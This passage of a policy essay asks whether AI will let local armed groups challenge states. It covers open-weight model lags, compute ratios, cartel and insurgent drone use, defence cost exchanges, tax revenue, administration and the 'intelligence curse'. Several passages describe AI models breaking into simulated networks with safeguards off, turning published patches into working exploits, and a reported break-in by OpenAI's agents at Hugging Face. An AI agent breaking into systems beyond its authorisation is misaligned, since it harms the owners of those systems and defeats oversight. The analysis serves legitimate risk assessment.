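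The same formula applies to the other routes. A stolen frontier model starts level with the frontier but falls to half the frontier length after 4.7 months, unless the thief can improve it. A group with only consumer graphics chips may have to wait about a year, which would leave it at 17% of the frontier length. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such chips reached the level of a given frontier model within about a year.

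These percentages depend heavily on the doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of about eight months, which would put an actor four months behind at 71% and one seven months behind at 55%. Later models have exceeded the February trend, so the shares may be lower than 55% and 36%. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

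The lag measures distance from the frontier, but the government may be behind the frontier too. A poor government without access to the newest closed models might download the same open-weight model as the movement. Any advantage in AI would then depend on how much each side could do with that model.

### Why one good model isn't enough

Running a downloaded model takes chips and power, so a group's compute limits how much work its AI can do at once. If each copy needs 10 kilowatts, a government with 10 megawatts can run 1,000 copies and a local movement with 100 kilowatts can run ten. Real servers handle many requests at a time, but the ratio stays at about 100 to 1 however much power a copy needs, provided both sides run the same model equally efficiently.

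That is also the ratio of their security budgets, because in this example both sides spend the same share on chips. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the movement pays about $2 million for its 70 chips and the government about $210 million for its 7,000, roughly 2% of each side's annual security budget. A patron could quickly reduce the government's advantage to about 9 to 1 by lending the movement a megawatt of computing capacity.

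The government also needs its copies for more tasks, from protecting ministries to processing tax returns. If it uses only a twentieth of them in the contested region, its advantage there falls to 5 to 1, the same as its advantage in money. But it can reassign copies from one region to another within minutes, which it can't do with soldiers.

Running more copies of an AI model can only partly make up for lower capability. Ten copies can try ten approaches to a problem, and one may work. But if a step is beyond the model, extra copies will mostly fail at the same point. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them.

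Both sides also need people to choose the targets, notice when the model is wrong and keep the machines working. Kempkey and colleagues find that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. They cite a report that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. A movement that can already recruit people with such skills will gain more from a model than a movement that can't.

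A less obvious limit on local actors is their lack of usable data. A government can connect its models to tax files, phone records and border cameras. A local movement may know its home valley better than any ministry does, but much of that knowledge is in people's heads, where a model can't use it. A model also can't supply the drones, radios or explosives needed to carry out its plans.

Chip controls are far better at limiting how many copies of an AI a group can run than at stopping it from running one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track shipments and that chips transmit their location, to keep them from terrorists. But the movement's 70 chips would fit in about nine servers, which a lorry could carry over a border, and the movement might also seize chips that a university or company already owns. Seven thousand chips are much harder to smuggle and need a building with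 its own large power supply. Export controls aimed at the whole country could therefore hurt the government more than the movement. They help the government only if they let it buy chips but stop its rivals from buying them.

### Whether a few can keep the strongest abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had also limited access to its model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners. Defenders had a head start of about five months before GLM-5.3 became an open-weight model. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that malicious actors had abilities similar to those Anthropic had held back.

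This sequence supports the view that AI spreads fast enough to arm local actors. Axios reports that hackers have already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Official safeguards may also miss the models that local actors are most likely to use. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

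The opposing view is that a few companies and governments will keep the strongest abilities, because the frontier has moved on by the time a copy arrives. Official testers examined two leading open-weight models in mid-2026 and found both well short of the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the frontier.

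In December two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with much stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nearly any militia could afford that, but AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and the public gets them with the safeguards on. OpenAI also has a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to selected customers. A militia would need OpenAI's permission to use either GPT-6 Cyber or the models without their safeguards. The test was limited because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position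 than AISI intended.

Which view is right for a particular country depends partly on how well its defenders use the months before a copy arrives. According to a paper summarised in Mediafax, 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of Chinese firms, which Anthropic had excluded. The gain over other large non-Chinese firms was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm it picked.

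Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair, and the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published repairs for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. A model several months behind the frontier is good enough to attack a ministry that updates its computers once a year. Such a ministry could use open-weight models to defend itself, as the model-sharing company Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 during a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but only if it had staff who could run them.

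Local actors are therefore likely to get useful AI soon after the leaders do, and this AI will matter most where the government is slow to repair its systems. They are much less likely to match the leaders in the newest abilities or in the number of copies they can run, though exclusive access is also dangerous if the few who have it want to seize power. Their lag would grow if the handful of companies that publish the best open-weight models stopped doing so, as Z.ai briefly did in August. The lag would shrink again if even one of them resumed.

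## Whether AI would make armed challenge to the state cheaper

AI could make fighting cheaper for a movement that has obtained a good model. Drones that find their own targets would give it a precision that once required an air force. Software could do some of the work of pilots, lookouts and staff officers, and could sort intelligence and draft plans faster than people can. The movement could also use AI to break into the computer networks behind hospitals, power stations and tax offices. An attacker needs only one way in, so the government has to protect all of those networks. But the government can use AI for the same purposes, so the overall effect depends on how much each side's costs change.

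### Fewer trained people

Drones have already reduced the training needed for an air attack. Learning to fly one takes a week, compared with a year or two for a conventional aircraft, according to an estimate quoted in a Trinidad Tribune report on Colombia. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* predicts that criminal groups will need far fewer gunmen and lookouts as remote systems take over their work. A smaller group has fewer wages to pay and fewer members who might inform on it.

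There is less evidence on planning. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, because one person could get expert advice without recruiting anyone. They are moderately confident of this, but expect attacks to remain physically difficult to carry out. They study catastrophic terrorism, which takes far less organisation than ruling a province.

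States provide the clearest examples of AI in military intelligence. Israel used AI to sort large amounts of intelligence and select targets before its drones hit Iranian radars and missile sites in June 2025, according to *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* in The New Atlantis. A local movement could run similar software, but it has much less intelligence to sort.

### How much of Mexico's drone violence involved AI

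People who argue that technology is arming local actors cite Mexico most often. Its defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. These figures come from *Illicit Innovation*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, published in June 2025.

Later counts are much lower. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found 221 attacks with armed drones from 2021 to 2025. The ministry had counted 600 in the first half of that period. La Nación's *Cerca de 220 incidentes con drones del crimen organizado en cinco años* (December 2026) gives the most recent figure, about 220 for the same five years. This is probably the same count,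 because the researcher Suat Cubukcu presented both.

The gap probably arises because NCITE and the ministry collect their data differently. NCITE used the conflict database ACLED, which relies heavily on news reports and so misses attacks that journalists don't hear about. The ministry's records may also be incomplete. Two specialists quoted in La Opinión's *Los cárteles mexicanos intensifican sus ataques con drones* (2026) say many attacks never reach the official registers.

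The newer numbers therefore can't be used to extend the ministry's series to 2026. A separate study, described in Latin Post's *Armed Civilians Attack Jalisco State Police With Explosive Drones, Injuring One Officer* (2026), found that attacks rose from 35 in 2023 to 77 in 2024. ACLED also recorded more attacks in 2024 than in any other year, according to N+'s *Reportan Ataques con Drones en la Mitad del País*. But a single campaign can distort a yearly total. NCITE attributes 20 attacks in 2024 to the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana, and 15 of them happened within 72 hours.

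None of these counts records whether a drone used AI, so AI's share of the rise is unknown, but it was probably close to zero. Attacks had already risen from 5 a year to 233 by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November. CSIS describes ordinary quadcopters carrying explosives, and Brookings says that precise targeting is still a challenge for criminal groups. In *WEBINAR RECAP* (2026), NCITE's researchers treat AI-enabled autonomy as a future benefit to cartels. AI may have helped the cartels a little with learning, since Small Wars Journal lists it among their sources of knowledge, alongside online media and people with experience of the war in Ukraine.

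Some descriptions give AI a much larger role. OECD's *Mexican Drug Cartels Use AI-Enabled Drones to Escalate Violence* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the cartels' drones as AI systems on the grounds that they navigate and find targets at least partly by themselves. A definition that broad might also include a hobbyist's drone that holds its position in the wind. The Mexican figures mostly show how quickly armed groups adopt a cheap commercial product, and anyone who cites them as evidence about AI should say so.

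The figures are also weak evidence about challenges to the state, because cartels have mostly used armed drones against civilians, community defence forces and rival groups. The 221 attacks killed 77 people over five years, in a country with more than 20,000 murders a year. Soldiers reported 16 attacks with drones and improvised explosives between February and October 2025, according to La Opinión.

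Fear of the attacks has had a larger effect than the deaths. According to Brookings, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel used drones to bomb rural parts of Michoacán so heavily that tens of thousands of people whose loyalty it couldn't win fled. This weakens the government's hold on the area, but it also leaves the cartel with fewer people to rule or tax. Drones may help cartels rule more through surveillance than through bombing, and Brookings expects cartels to use them to track mayors and activists.

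A group that can attack the state may choose not to. When Mexican forces went to capture the Jalisco cartel's leader in February 2026, the cartel apparently did not use its drones. Henry Ziemer of CSIS told AFP that cartels seem to be trying to limit escalation. But about two weeks later, gunmen in Jalisco attacked state police with explosive drones.

### Insurgents against armies

Colombia is a better test, because armed groups there aim more of their drones at the security forces. ACLED recorded 1 drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The counts differ, but both rose very fast. CSIS expects army units to become unwilling to move without protection against drones. If so, drones make every patrol more expensive, including those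 that are never attacked.

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, an al-Qaeda affiliate called JNIM is fighting several governments. UN monitors say it has the most advanced drones of any al-Qaeda or Islamic State affiliate in the region, but they call its drone attacks rudimentary, according to Infobae's *Drones para atacar y rescates multimillonarios para financiarse* (2026). JNIM uses modified commercial drones and drones it has captured from government forces. In February 2026, about 40 fighters from the Islamic State's local affiliate attacked the international airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and flew several drones during the attack. The monitors think the fighters probably used the drones for scouting and coordination.

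Infobae also reports that deaths from air and drone attacks in Africa's conflicts with Islamist groups rose by 42% in a year, from 4,221 to 5,980. About 80% of the deaths came from air strikes, most of which governments presumably carried out, since the insurgents have no air forces. Allen's *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* still concludes that cheaper drones have given non-state groups an advantage. The two findings are compatible, because an army can do most of the killing from the air while insurgents make its bases and convoys more expensive to protect.

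Rebels in Myanmar gained an early lead with drones and then lost much of it. In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive in northern Shan State, often bombing army posts with commercial drones, and by August 2024 they had captured the town of Lashio, where the army had its regional headquarters. The army then bought drones and jammers, many of them Chinese, and retook several towns in 2025. Newly introduced conscription also helped the army, as did China, which pressed the rebels to stop fighting and arranged the return of Lashio.

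These cases involve little or no documented AI, but they suggest where AI would matter. Latin American governments currently rely on jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that could finish its flight without a pilot would make much of their jamming equipment useless, and governments would have to pay for other defences.

### Cyberattack on services the state must protect everywhere

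AI's role in cyberattacks is much easier to see, because testers can give a model a network and watch what it does. A typical run in AISI's December test of OpenAI's newest models cost $168, while a professional team would charge thousands of dollars for similar work.

The result shows that the labour in a break-in can become very cheap. But the test had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards, so it doesn't show that an insurgent could shut down a country's hospitals for $168. A real attacker also has to turn access into lasting damage, and a ministry with good backups may recover within days.

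If the movement in the invented country could buy such runs at $168 each, 1% of its annual budget (about $1 million) would pay for about 6,000. Suppose the government and its public services use 3,000 separate networks. The movement could then try each one about twice. The government doesn't know which networks are weak, so it has to protect them all. At an assumed $50,000 per network, that would cost $150 million a year, about 150 times what the movement spent.

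The bill is only 1.5% of the government's security budget, even though the ratio looks very unfavourable. The same money also protects the networks from ordinary criminals and foreign spies, whom the government would have to keep out anyway. Software defences are also easy to copy. Once someone has written a fix for a flaw, every office with the same software can install it, whereas a guard at one power station does not protect the next. For a poor government, finding people to install the fixes may be harder than finding the money.

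### The cost exchange

By the same arithmetic, the government fares worse against drones if it has to stop them with expensive missiles. Suppose each dollar the movement spends on attack takes $50 to defend against. If the movement spent its whole $100 million a year on attacks, the government would have to spend $5 billion of its $10 billion on defence. Its budget would be only twice what it needed, so its advantage would fall from 100:1 to 2:1. At $100 of defence per dollar of attack, the advantage would disappear.

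For some weapons, it is realistic for a defender to spend 50 times as much as the attacker. El Faro's *Mexican Cartels Export Ukraine’s Drone Warfare to Guatemala* puts the price of the drones that recently halted a fifth of the world's oil supply at no more than $50,000 each. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* prices a missile that can intercept an insurgent group's drones at about $3 million. If each drone costs $50,000 and takes one missile to intercept, the defender spends about 60 times as much as the attacker.

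Defence no longer has to cost that much. Ukrainian companies make small interceptor drones that destroy other drones by hitting them, and one of the best known, the Sting, cost about $2,500 in 2025. If the government needs two of these to stop each $50,000 drone, it spends $5,000, or ten cents for each dollar the movement spends. The movement can respond by switching to quadcopters at about $2,000 each. If each quadcopter also takes two interceptors to stop, the government's spending rises back to $2.50 for each dollar of attack.

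Interceptors also need radars and crews, including someone on duty at night. The last column of the table adds an assumed $1 billion a year for this, enough to equip 1,000 sites at $1 million each. In every row, the movement spends its entire $100 million on drones.

| Movement's drones | Government's defence | Cost of stopping them all | Defence cost per dollar of attack | Government's advantage | Advantage after paying for sites |
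|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at $50,000 | One $3 million missile each | $6 billion | $60 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2,000 at $50,000 | Two $2,500 interceptors each | $10 million | $0.10 | 1,000 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 50,000 at $2,000 | Two $2,500 interceptors each | $250 million | $2.50 | 40 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Cheap interceptors make a nearly ruinous exchange affordable for the government, but they don't restore the original ratio of 100 to 1. Most of the remaining cost comes from the number of places the government has to protect. Even if the movement bought only $10 million worth of the larger drones, the government would pay about $1 billion, or $100 for each dollar the movement spent. The movement therefore gets most of its effect from the first few drones, which show that it could strike anywhere, and gains much less from the next thousand.

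Colombia first bought $25 million of equipment to protect its military bases, according to CSIS. Its planned National Anti-Drone Shield will cost $1.7 billion, according to *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts*, a summary from Florida International University.

The table probably makes the movement look stronger than it is, because an armed group also has to pay its fighters and can't spend all its money on drones. CSIS points out that most armed groups can't manufacture drones and have to buy commercial ones, so a government can also make each attack more expensive by disrupting their suppliers. But the table assumes that every interception works and leaves out the damage when one fails. A $3 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $500 million refinery, and an advantage of 8 to 1 doesn't account for the harm to people living near a refinery that burns.

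If the government had a 2 to 1 advantage in fighting strength, the share of the country it would hold would depend on decisiveness, which is how strongly such an advantage turns into a larger share of what is fought over. The government would not necessarily hold two-thirds.

### Governments get the same tools

The New Atlantis essay argues that AI and drones will weaken states' control of their territory. For most of history, a government could assume that bases and depots deep inside its borders were fairly safe, because an invader grew weaker as it advanced. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained on photographs to recognise the aircraft. If small groups can do the same, the essay argues, a state that can't protect its people will lose their loyalty, and companies or warlords could then take over regions the state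 rules only in name.

Ukraine and Israel, the essay's two main examples, are states with large intelligence services. Their operations show that a cheap drone can do enormous damage once someone has found the target and brought the drone close to it, but not that a militia could manage the rest of the operation, which took most of the skill. AI would have to replace much of that skill before these examples applied to militias.

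One objection is that governments will use the same tools on a larger scale, which the essay partly accepts. It predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will adapt by using AI to watch their populations and harden their borders. Fragmentation would then mainly threaten states that are already weak.

Haiti's security forces killed at least 1,243 people in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to a Human Rights Watch report cited in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. That is about 16 times as many as NCITE attributes to armed criminal drones in Mexico over five years. At least 60 of the dead were children or adults who reportedly didn't belong to a gang. Yet gangs still held most of the capital at the end of 2026, so using drones on a larger scale has not been enough to retake it.

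Forecasts of fragmentation often include AI's benefits to the attacker but omit its benefits to the defender. Suppose a government outspends an armed movement 100 to 1, and AI makes the movement's money go three times as far and the government's twice as far. The government's effective advantage falls to about 67 to 1. An analyst who forgot the government's gain would put it at 33 to 1, about half the correct figure. Comparing the price of a $50,000 drone with that of the $3 million missile used to shoot it down is the same mistake if the government could have bought a $2,500 interceptor instead.

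A government's new defences do not necessarily protect everyone. CSIS notes that hardening military bases does little for villages that criminals bomb to extort money, and that covering the countryside in jammers would cost too much and disrupt civilian communications. Amaya reports that Mexico has placed 165 counter-drone systems along its northern border, but most attacks happen further south, in Michoacán, Guerrero and Sinaloa. The invented government would probably also protect its capital, airports and power stations first, leaving people in the contested region to wait longest. The movement could become the only force they see every day, even though the government still spends many times more.

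## Whether the state could keep its revenue, administration and consent

A government can lose control of a region without a military defeat. A local actor can start governing in its place if the government can't pay its police, its courts fall years behind, or people stop accepting its right to command them. AI could cause any of these failures, but it also gives governments new ways to prevent them.

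### Taxes on work

Most rich countries tax work heavily, so if AI replaced workers, a government could lose revenue from income tax and social security contributions. It would then have to borrow, raise other taxes or cut spending. If it cut the pay of soldiers and police, some would leave or take bribes, and a local actor with money could hire them.

Suppose half of the hypothetical government's revenue comes from taxes on work, and total wages fall by a third. Revenue then falls by a sixth. If the security budget is cut in proportion, it falls from $10 billion to about $8.3 billion. In the case where each dollar of attack took $50 to defend against, the government needed $5 billion for defence, so its security budget would fall from twice what it needed to about 1.7 times.

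In rich countries, taxes on labour raise slightly less than half of tax revenue. In the average OECD country in 2023, personal income tax brought in 23.7% of tax revenue and social security contributions 25.5%, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The total of 49.2% overstates labour's share because people also pay income tax on pensions, rents and dividends. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries, where personal income tax raised 8.6% of GDP, including 6.0 percentage points from employees' pay. Applying that ratio to the OECD average for income tax, then adding social security contributions and payroll taxes, gives a labour share of about 44%.

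The table shows what a one-third fall in wages does under different assumptions.

| Share of revenue from work | What happens to other revenue | Change in total revenue | Security budget | Government's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | −17% | $8.3 billion | 1.7 to 1 |
| 44% | Nothing | −15% | $8.5 billion | 1.7 to 1 |
| 50% | Lost wages become profits, taxed at half the rate | −8% | $9.2 billion | 1.8 to 1 |
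| 50% | Other taxes bring in a third more | None | $10 billion | 2 to 1 |

The lost revenue weakens the government much less than the cost exchange, which had already cut its advantage from 100:1 to 2:1. With cheap interceptors, the same loss of revenue would reduce the advantage from 8:1 to 6.7:1. The government could also protect the army's budget by cutting schools and pensions instead, but it would lose support.

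A one-third fall in wages is also an extreme assumption. AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, according to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*. The paper models a 10% fall in employment. If the displaced workers find no new jobs and a few firms charge monopoly prices for AI, federal labour taxes fall by 1.5 percentage points of GDP and business taxes rise by only 0.2. The net loss is about 5% of total federal, state and local revenue. If the workers find new jobs, total revenue rises.

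In RAND's other two scenarios, competition or open-weight models keep AI cheap. Companies then pass their savings on to customers, so prices and profits fall and the state collects less corporate tax. The same conditions would also help a movement that wants a good model at a low price.

### Growth and other taxes

Growth could make up for much of the loss. Official forecasters expect American government debt to reach 175% of GDP in 2056. CNews' *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026) reports that economists at Harvard and the Brookings Institution estimated it would reach only 136% if AI made productivity grow half a percentage point faster each year. If most of the gains went to high earners, it would reach 126%, because they pay higher tax rates. The economists treat large job losses as a separate scenario.

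Taxing companies instead of workers is difficult. *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that American companies' pre-tax earnings rose by 30% in a year while their tax payments collapsed, partly because new rules let them write off more investment. It estimates that if labour's share of national income fell by ten percentage points, Australia and South Korea, which tax capital fairly heavily, would lose little, but Italy's budget deficit could more than double.

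Governments could tax AI directly, but Americans spend only about $700 billion a year on building and running models, less than a twentieth of the country's wage bill. According to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), such a tax would also slow adoption. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* suggests relying on consumption taxes once AI displaces labour. Those taxes could also fail if AI systems eventually absorbed a growing share of resources, since people would then consume a smaller share of what the economy produced.

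The latest OECD figures show no sign of tax revenue eroding. Average tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 countries. But these figures predate AI that could do long tasks unaided, so they are weak evidence of what will happen next.

The countries most likely to fragment depend less on taxing wages. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, low-income countries collect about 13% of GDP in tax, compared with 31% in high-income countries, and on average they get more than half of it from taxes on goods and services. AI could still reduce this revenue, because people who lose their wages buy less. Armed groups threaten it more directly, since they can seize the ports and border posts where governments collect some of these taxes. A poor country might also lose jobs to AI without being able to tax the profits, because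 foreign companies would earn them elsewhere. The wage calculation therefore applies best to rich countries, which also have the most ways to replace lost revenue.

### Whether officials can keep up

Governments can regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term "legibility" for how well a government can see and record what people and organisations do. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to start an "arms race" over legibility. A government could use AGI to analyse payments, camera footage and other records as they come in, but people could also use it to invent identities or build financial structures too complicated for an inspector to follow. Digital payments have already made ordinary trade easier to tax, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

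Officials could also lose track of activity that nobody is hiding. If billions of AI agents trade, apply for permits and file complaints for their users, the volume could overwhelm an office that still reads each document. In Hammond's scenario, the volume overwhelms the courts, and tax inspectors can audit almost nobody because AI accountants have made every return complicated.

The US Federal Communications Commission faced such a flood in 2017, before modern language models existed, when it received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one student had generated 7.7 million of them with simple software. The fake comments made the consultation almost useless as a guide to public opinion, but the agency still repealed the rules that December.

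Evidence from the courts is harder to interpret. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions in which judges dealt with material that AI had made up, such as non-existent precedents. Checking this material wastes judges' time. But testing Hammond's prediction would require knowing whether courts received more filings overall or took longer to decide them, and a count of bad filings doesn't show either.

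Suppose the invented country's courts decide 100,000 cases a year, and AI raises the number of new cases from 100,000 to 300,000 a year. If the courts right away adopt software that lets judges work three times as fast, they keep up. If they adopt it a year late, they have a backlog of 200,000 cases, and if they adopt it five years late, the backlog is a million. People with an urgent land dispute may then take it to a local commander who will settle it within a week. The Taliban gained support in rural Afghanistan partly by offering faster justice than the government's courts did.

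A filing fee would deter many automated claims, but it would also keep out poor people with valid ones. Better software could avoid that problem. Bullock and colleagues point out that the American tax authority audits many poor families because their returns are simple enough for its old, rule-based program to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich, which is the opposite of what Hammond predicts.

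A government that buys the software must also act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a model that helped a government find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged didn't exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A camera network that spots the movement's fighters will help the invented government only if police then go to the right village.

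Where officials do act on what they see, cheap monitoring could make the state much stronger. An AI model can watch every camera all the time, whereas police now usually look at footage after someone reports a crime. Officials could then punish minor offences that they used to overlook. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall its driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues warn that enforcing every law this strictly could become oppressive, since many laws rely on officials' discretion.

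Automation also changes who has power inside the government. If one central system makes the decisions that thousands of an agency's officials used to make, the few people who control that system have power over the whole agency. The government may then be better at keeping its territory, but a small group could also take over the government more easily.

### Private bodies in place of public ones

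Hammond argues that people will turn away from public institutions as AI lowers transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure they keep to them. A passenger can't investigate every taxi driver, so a city licenses them all. If AI makes these checks easy, a private company can do them instead. Hammond's example, in the third essay of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, is New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as passengers switched to apps like Uber, which check drivers through ratings and tracking.

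He expects the same change in food inspection, schooling, policing and commercial disputes. Private providers can exclude people and don't have to respect customers' rights as a government does, so they may offer better security to those they let in. Consent could then weaken, because families who already pay for private schools and guards have less reason to support taxes for public ones. Public services then get worse, and more families leave.

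The taxi example supports only part of this argument. New York's taxi commission also licenses Uber's drivers and cars, and in 2018 the city capped the number of new cars and approved minimum pay for drivers. The apps took over much of the checking but not the power to make the rules. Private arbitration also depends on the state, because the loser usually pays knowing that a public court could seize its property. Hammond's mechanism leads to fragmentation only if private providers can defy the government as well as offer better service.

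Governments may also become customers of private providers, as the American government does in Hammond's scenario. An agency that runs on a hosted model can let go of the staff who used to do the work, but then it can't easily go back to using staff if the supplier raises the price, refuses certain uses or cuts the agency off.

Ukraine has experienced this kind of dependence with satellite internet. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his company's Starlink service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk, a foreign businessman, took neither territory nor governing authority from Ukraine, but he could veto one of its military operations.

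A government can reduce the risk by using several suppliers, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though this would leave it some months behind the frontier. It can also pass laws to compel a domestic company to keep supplying it. A poor country that buys from abroad has no such power. If one company ran the tax office, the police databases and the border cameras, it could put pressure on the whole country without holding any territory. That would be a step towards takeover rather than fragmentation, since a local militia couldn't do the same without its own supplier.

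Hammond also expects AI-made content to destroy the shared accounts of events that let citizens judge a government. If people can't agree whether an election was fair, the losers may not accept the winner's right to rule. Some may then obey a regional leader they trust more, though that leader would still need force and money to form a rival government.

There are ways to rebuild some of that trust. Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes on the social network X, where users add corrections to posts. A note appears only if enough people find it helpful, and support from users with different political views counts for more. Fakes could also make people value official identity documents and verified sources more, which would help whoever provides them. Hammond himself compares AI to the printing press, which contributed to civil wars and later to stronger nation states.

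### A state that no longer needs its people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that losing the taxes citizens pay could make rulers less dependent on everyone else, instead of weakening their governments. Governments now have a financial reason to build schools, courts and roads, because productive people pay more tax. People can also bargain with their labour and their votes. If AI does most of the work, governments will collect their money from AI companies and the companies that use AI. Spending on people will no longer bring in revenue, and people will have little left to bargain with.

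The argument is an analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil runs out and producing it still takes some workers. They also think surveillance and autonomous drones would let rulers spot and defeat most uprisings, so the state would be both rich and despotic.

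Oil states have had very different results, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, because a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to share the money. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI would have less to fear and could stop sharing at any time.

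Norway is a more hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Strong institutions would therefore have to be in place before AI revenue arrived.

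Drago and Laine suggest that one sign of the curse taking hold is that a typical government's sources of revenue start to resemble an oil state's. They note that corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. But the OECD's figures for 2023 show that Colombia already got 32.4% of its tax revenue from corporate taxes and Chile 25.3%, for reasons unrelated to AI. A sudden rise in the share of revenue that comes from AI companies would be better evidence.

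The two arguments about revenue can't both fully hold in the same country. A government that can't tax AI gets poorer and may lose territory, while one that can may stay rich but need its people less. In the invented country, new taxes on AI could replace the full sixth of revenue that the government lost. Its security budget would return to $10 billion, but the share of revenue from work would fall from a half to a third. That could lead to despotism, depending on who controlled the money.

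Income from AI would probably be harder for rebels to seize than income from diamonds or a toll road, because a data centre needs a large power supply, replacement chips, skilled engineers and customers who will pay whoever holds it. But a rich region with many data centres might want to keep the revenue for itself, and a government with enough money might not bother to rule regions that produce nothing it wants. Drago and Laine's example, Equatorial Guinea, has barely any state outside its security services. A despotic ruler in the capital could have almost no presence in the countryside, leaving room for a local actor to govern there.

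### When governments adopt AI

The speed of adoption matters most for administration, because courts and tax offices that adopt the same tools as their users can probably handle the extra work. It matters less for revenue, because the government has to change its tax laws and enforce them. Without those changes, falling wages make fragmentation more likely, especially if the government was already short of money. Private services also make it more likely, but only slightly while the state can still enforce its rules on them. The loss of shared information could help either a regional leader or a national leader who promises to restore order.

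Dependence on AI companies and the intelligence curse both favour concentration of power, and faster adoption could make them worse. A government that automates hastily is more likely to rely on one supplier and to dismiss the officials who could have done the work without that supplier. The invented government might clear its court backlog this way and keep the contested region, but it would then have fewer officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

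## What historical cases can show

No state has yet broken up or been taken over because of powerful AI, so people who forecast either outcome often argue from history. They compare AI to the printing press, cheap guns or the atomic bomb. These comparisons can be useful, but history contains so many inventions and collapses that a writer can nearly always find a pair that fits their forecast.

### How to use an analogue

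Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials to use history, advised them in *Thinking in Time* (1986) to list the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present before drawing a lesson from it. A slightly longer version of their method suits technology:

1. State the claimed cause and its effect in one sentence.
2. Check whether historians accept the explanation, and whether events happened in the right order.
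3. List the differences between then and now that could change the result.
4. Look for places with the same cause and the opposite outcome.

People most often skip the last step. They consider countries that broke up after an invention but overlook those that had the same invention and stayed whole.

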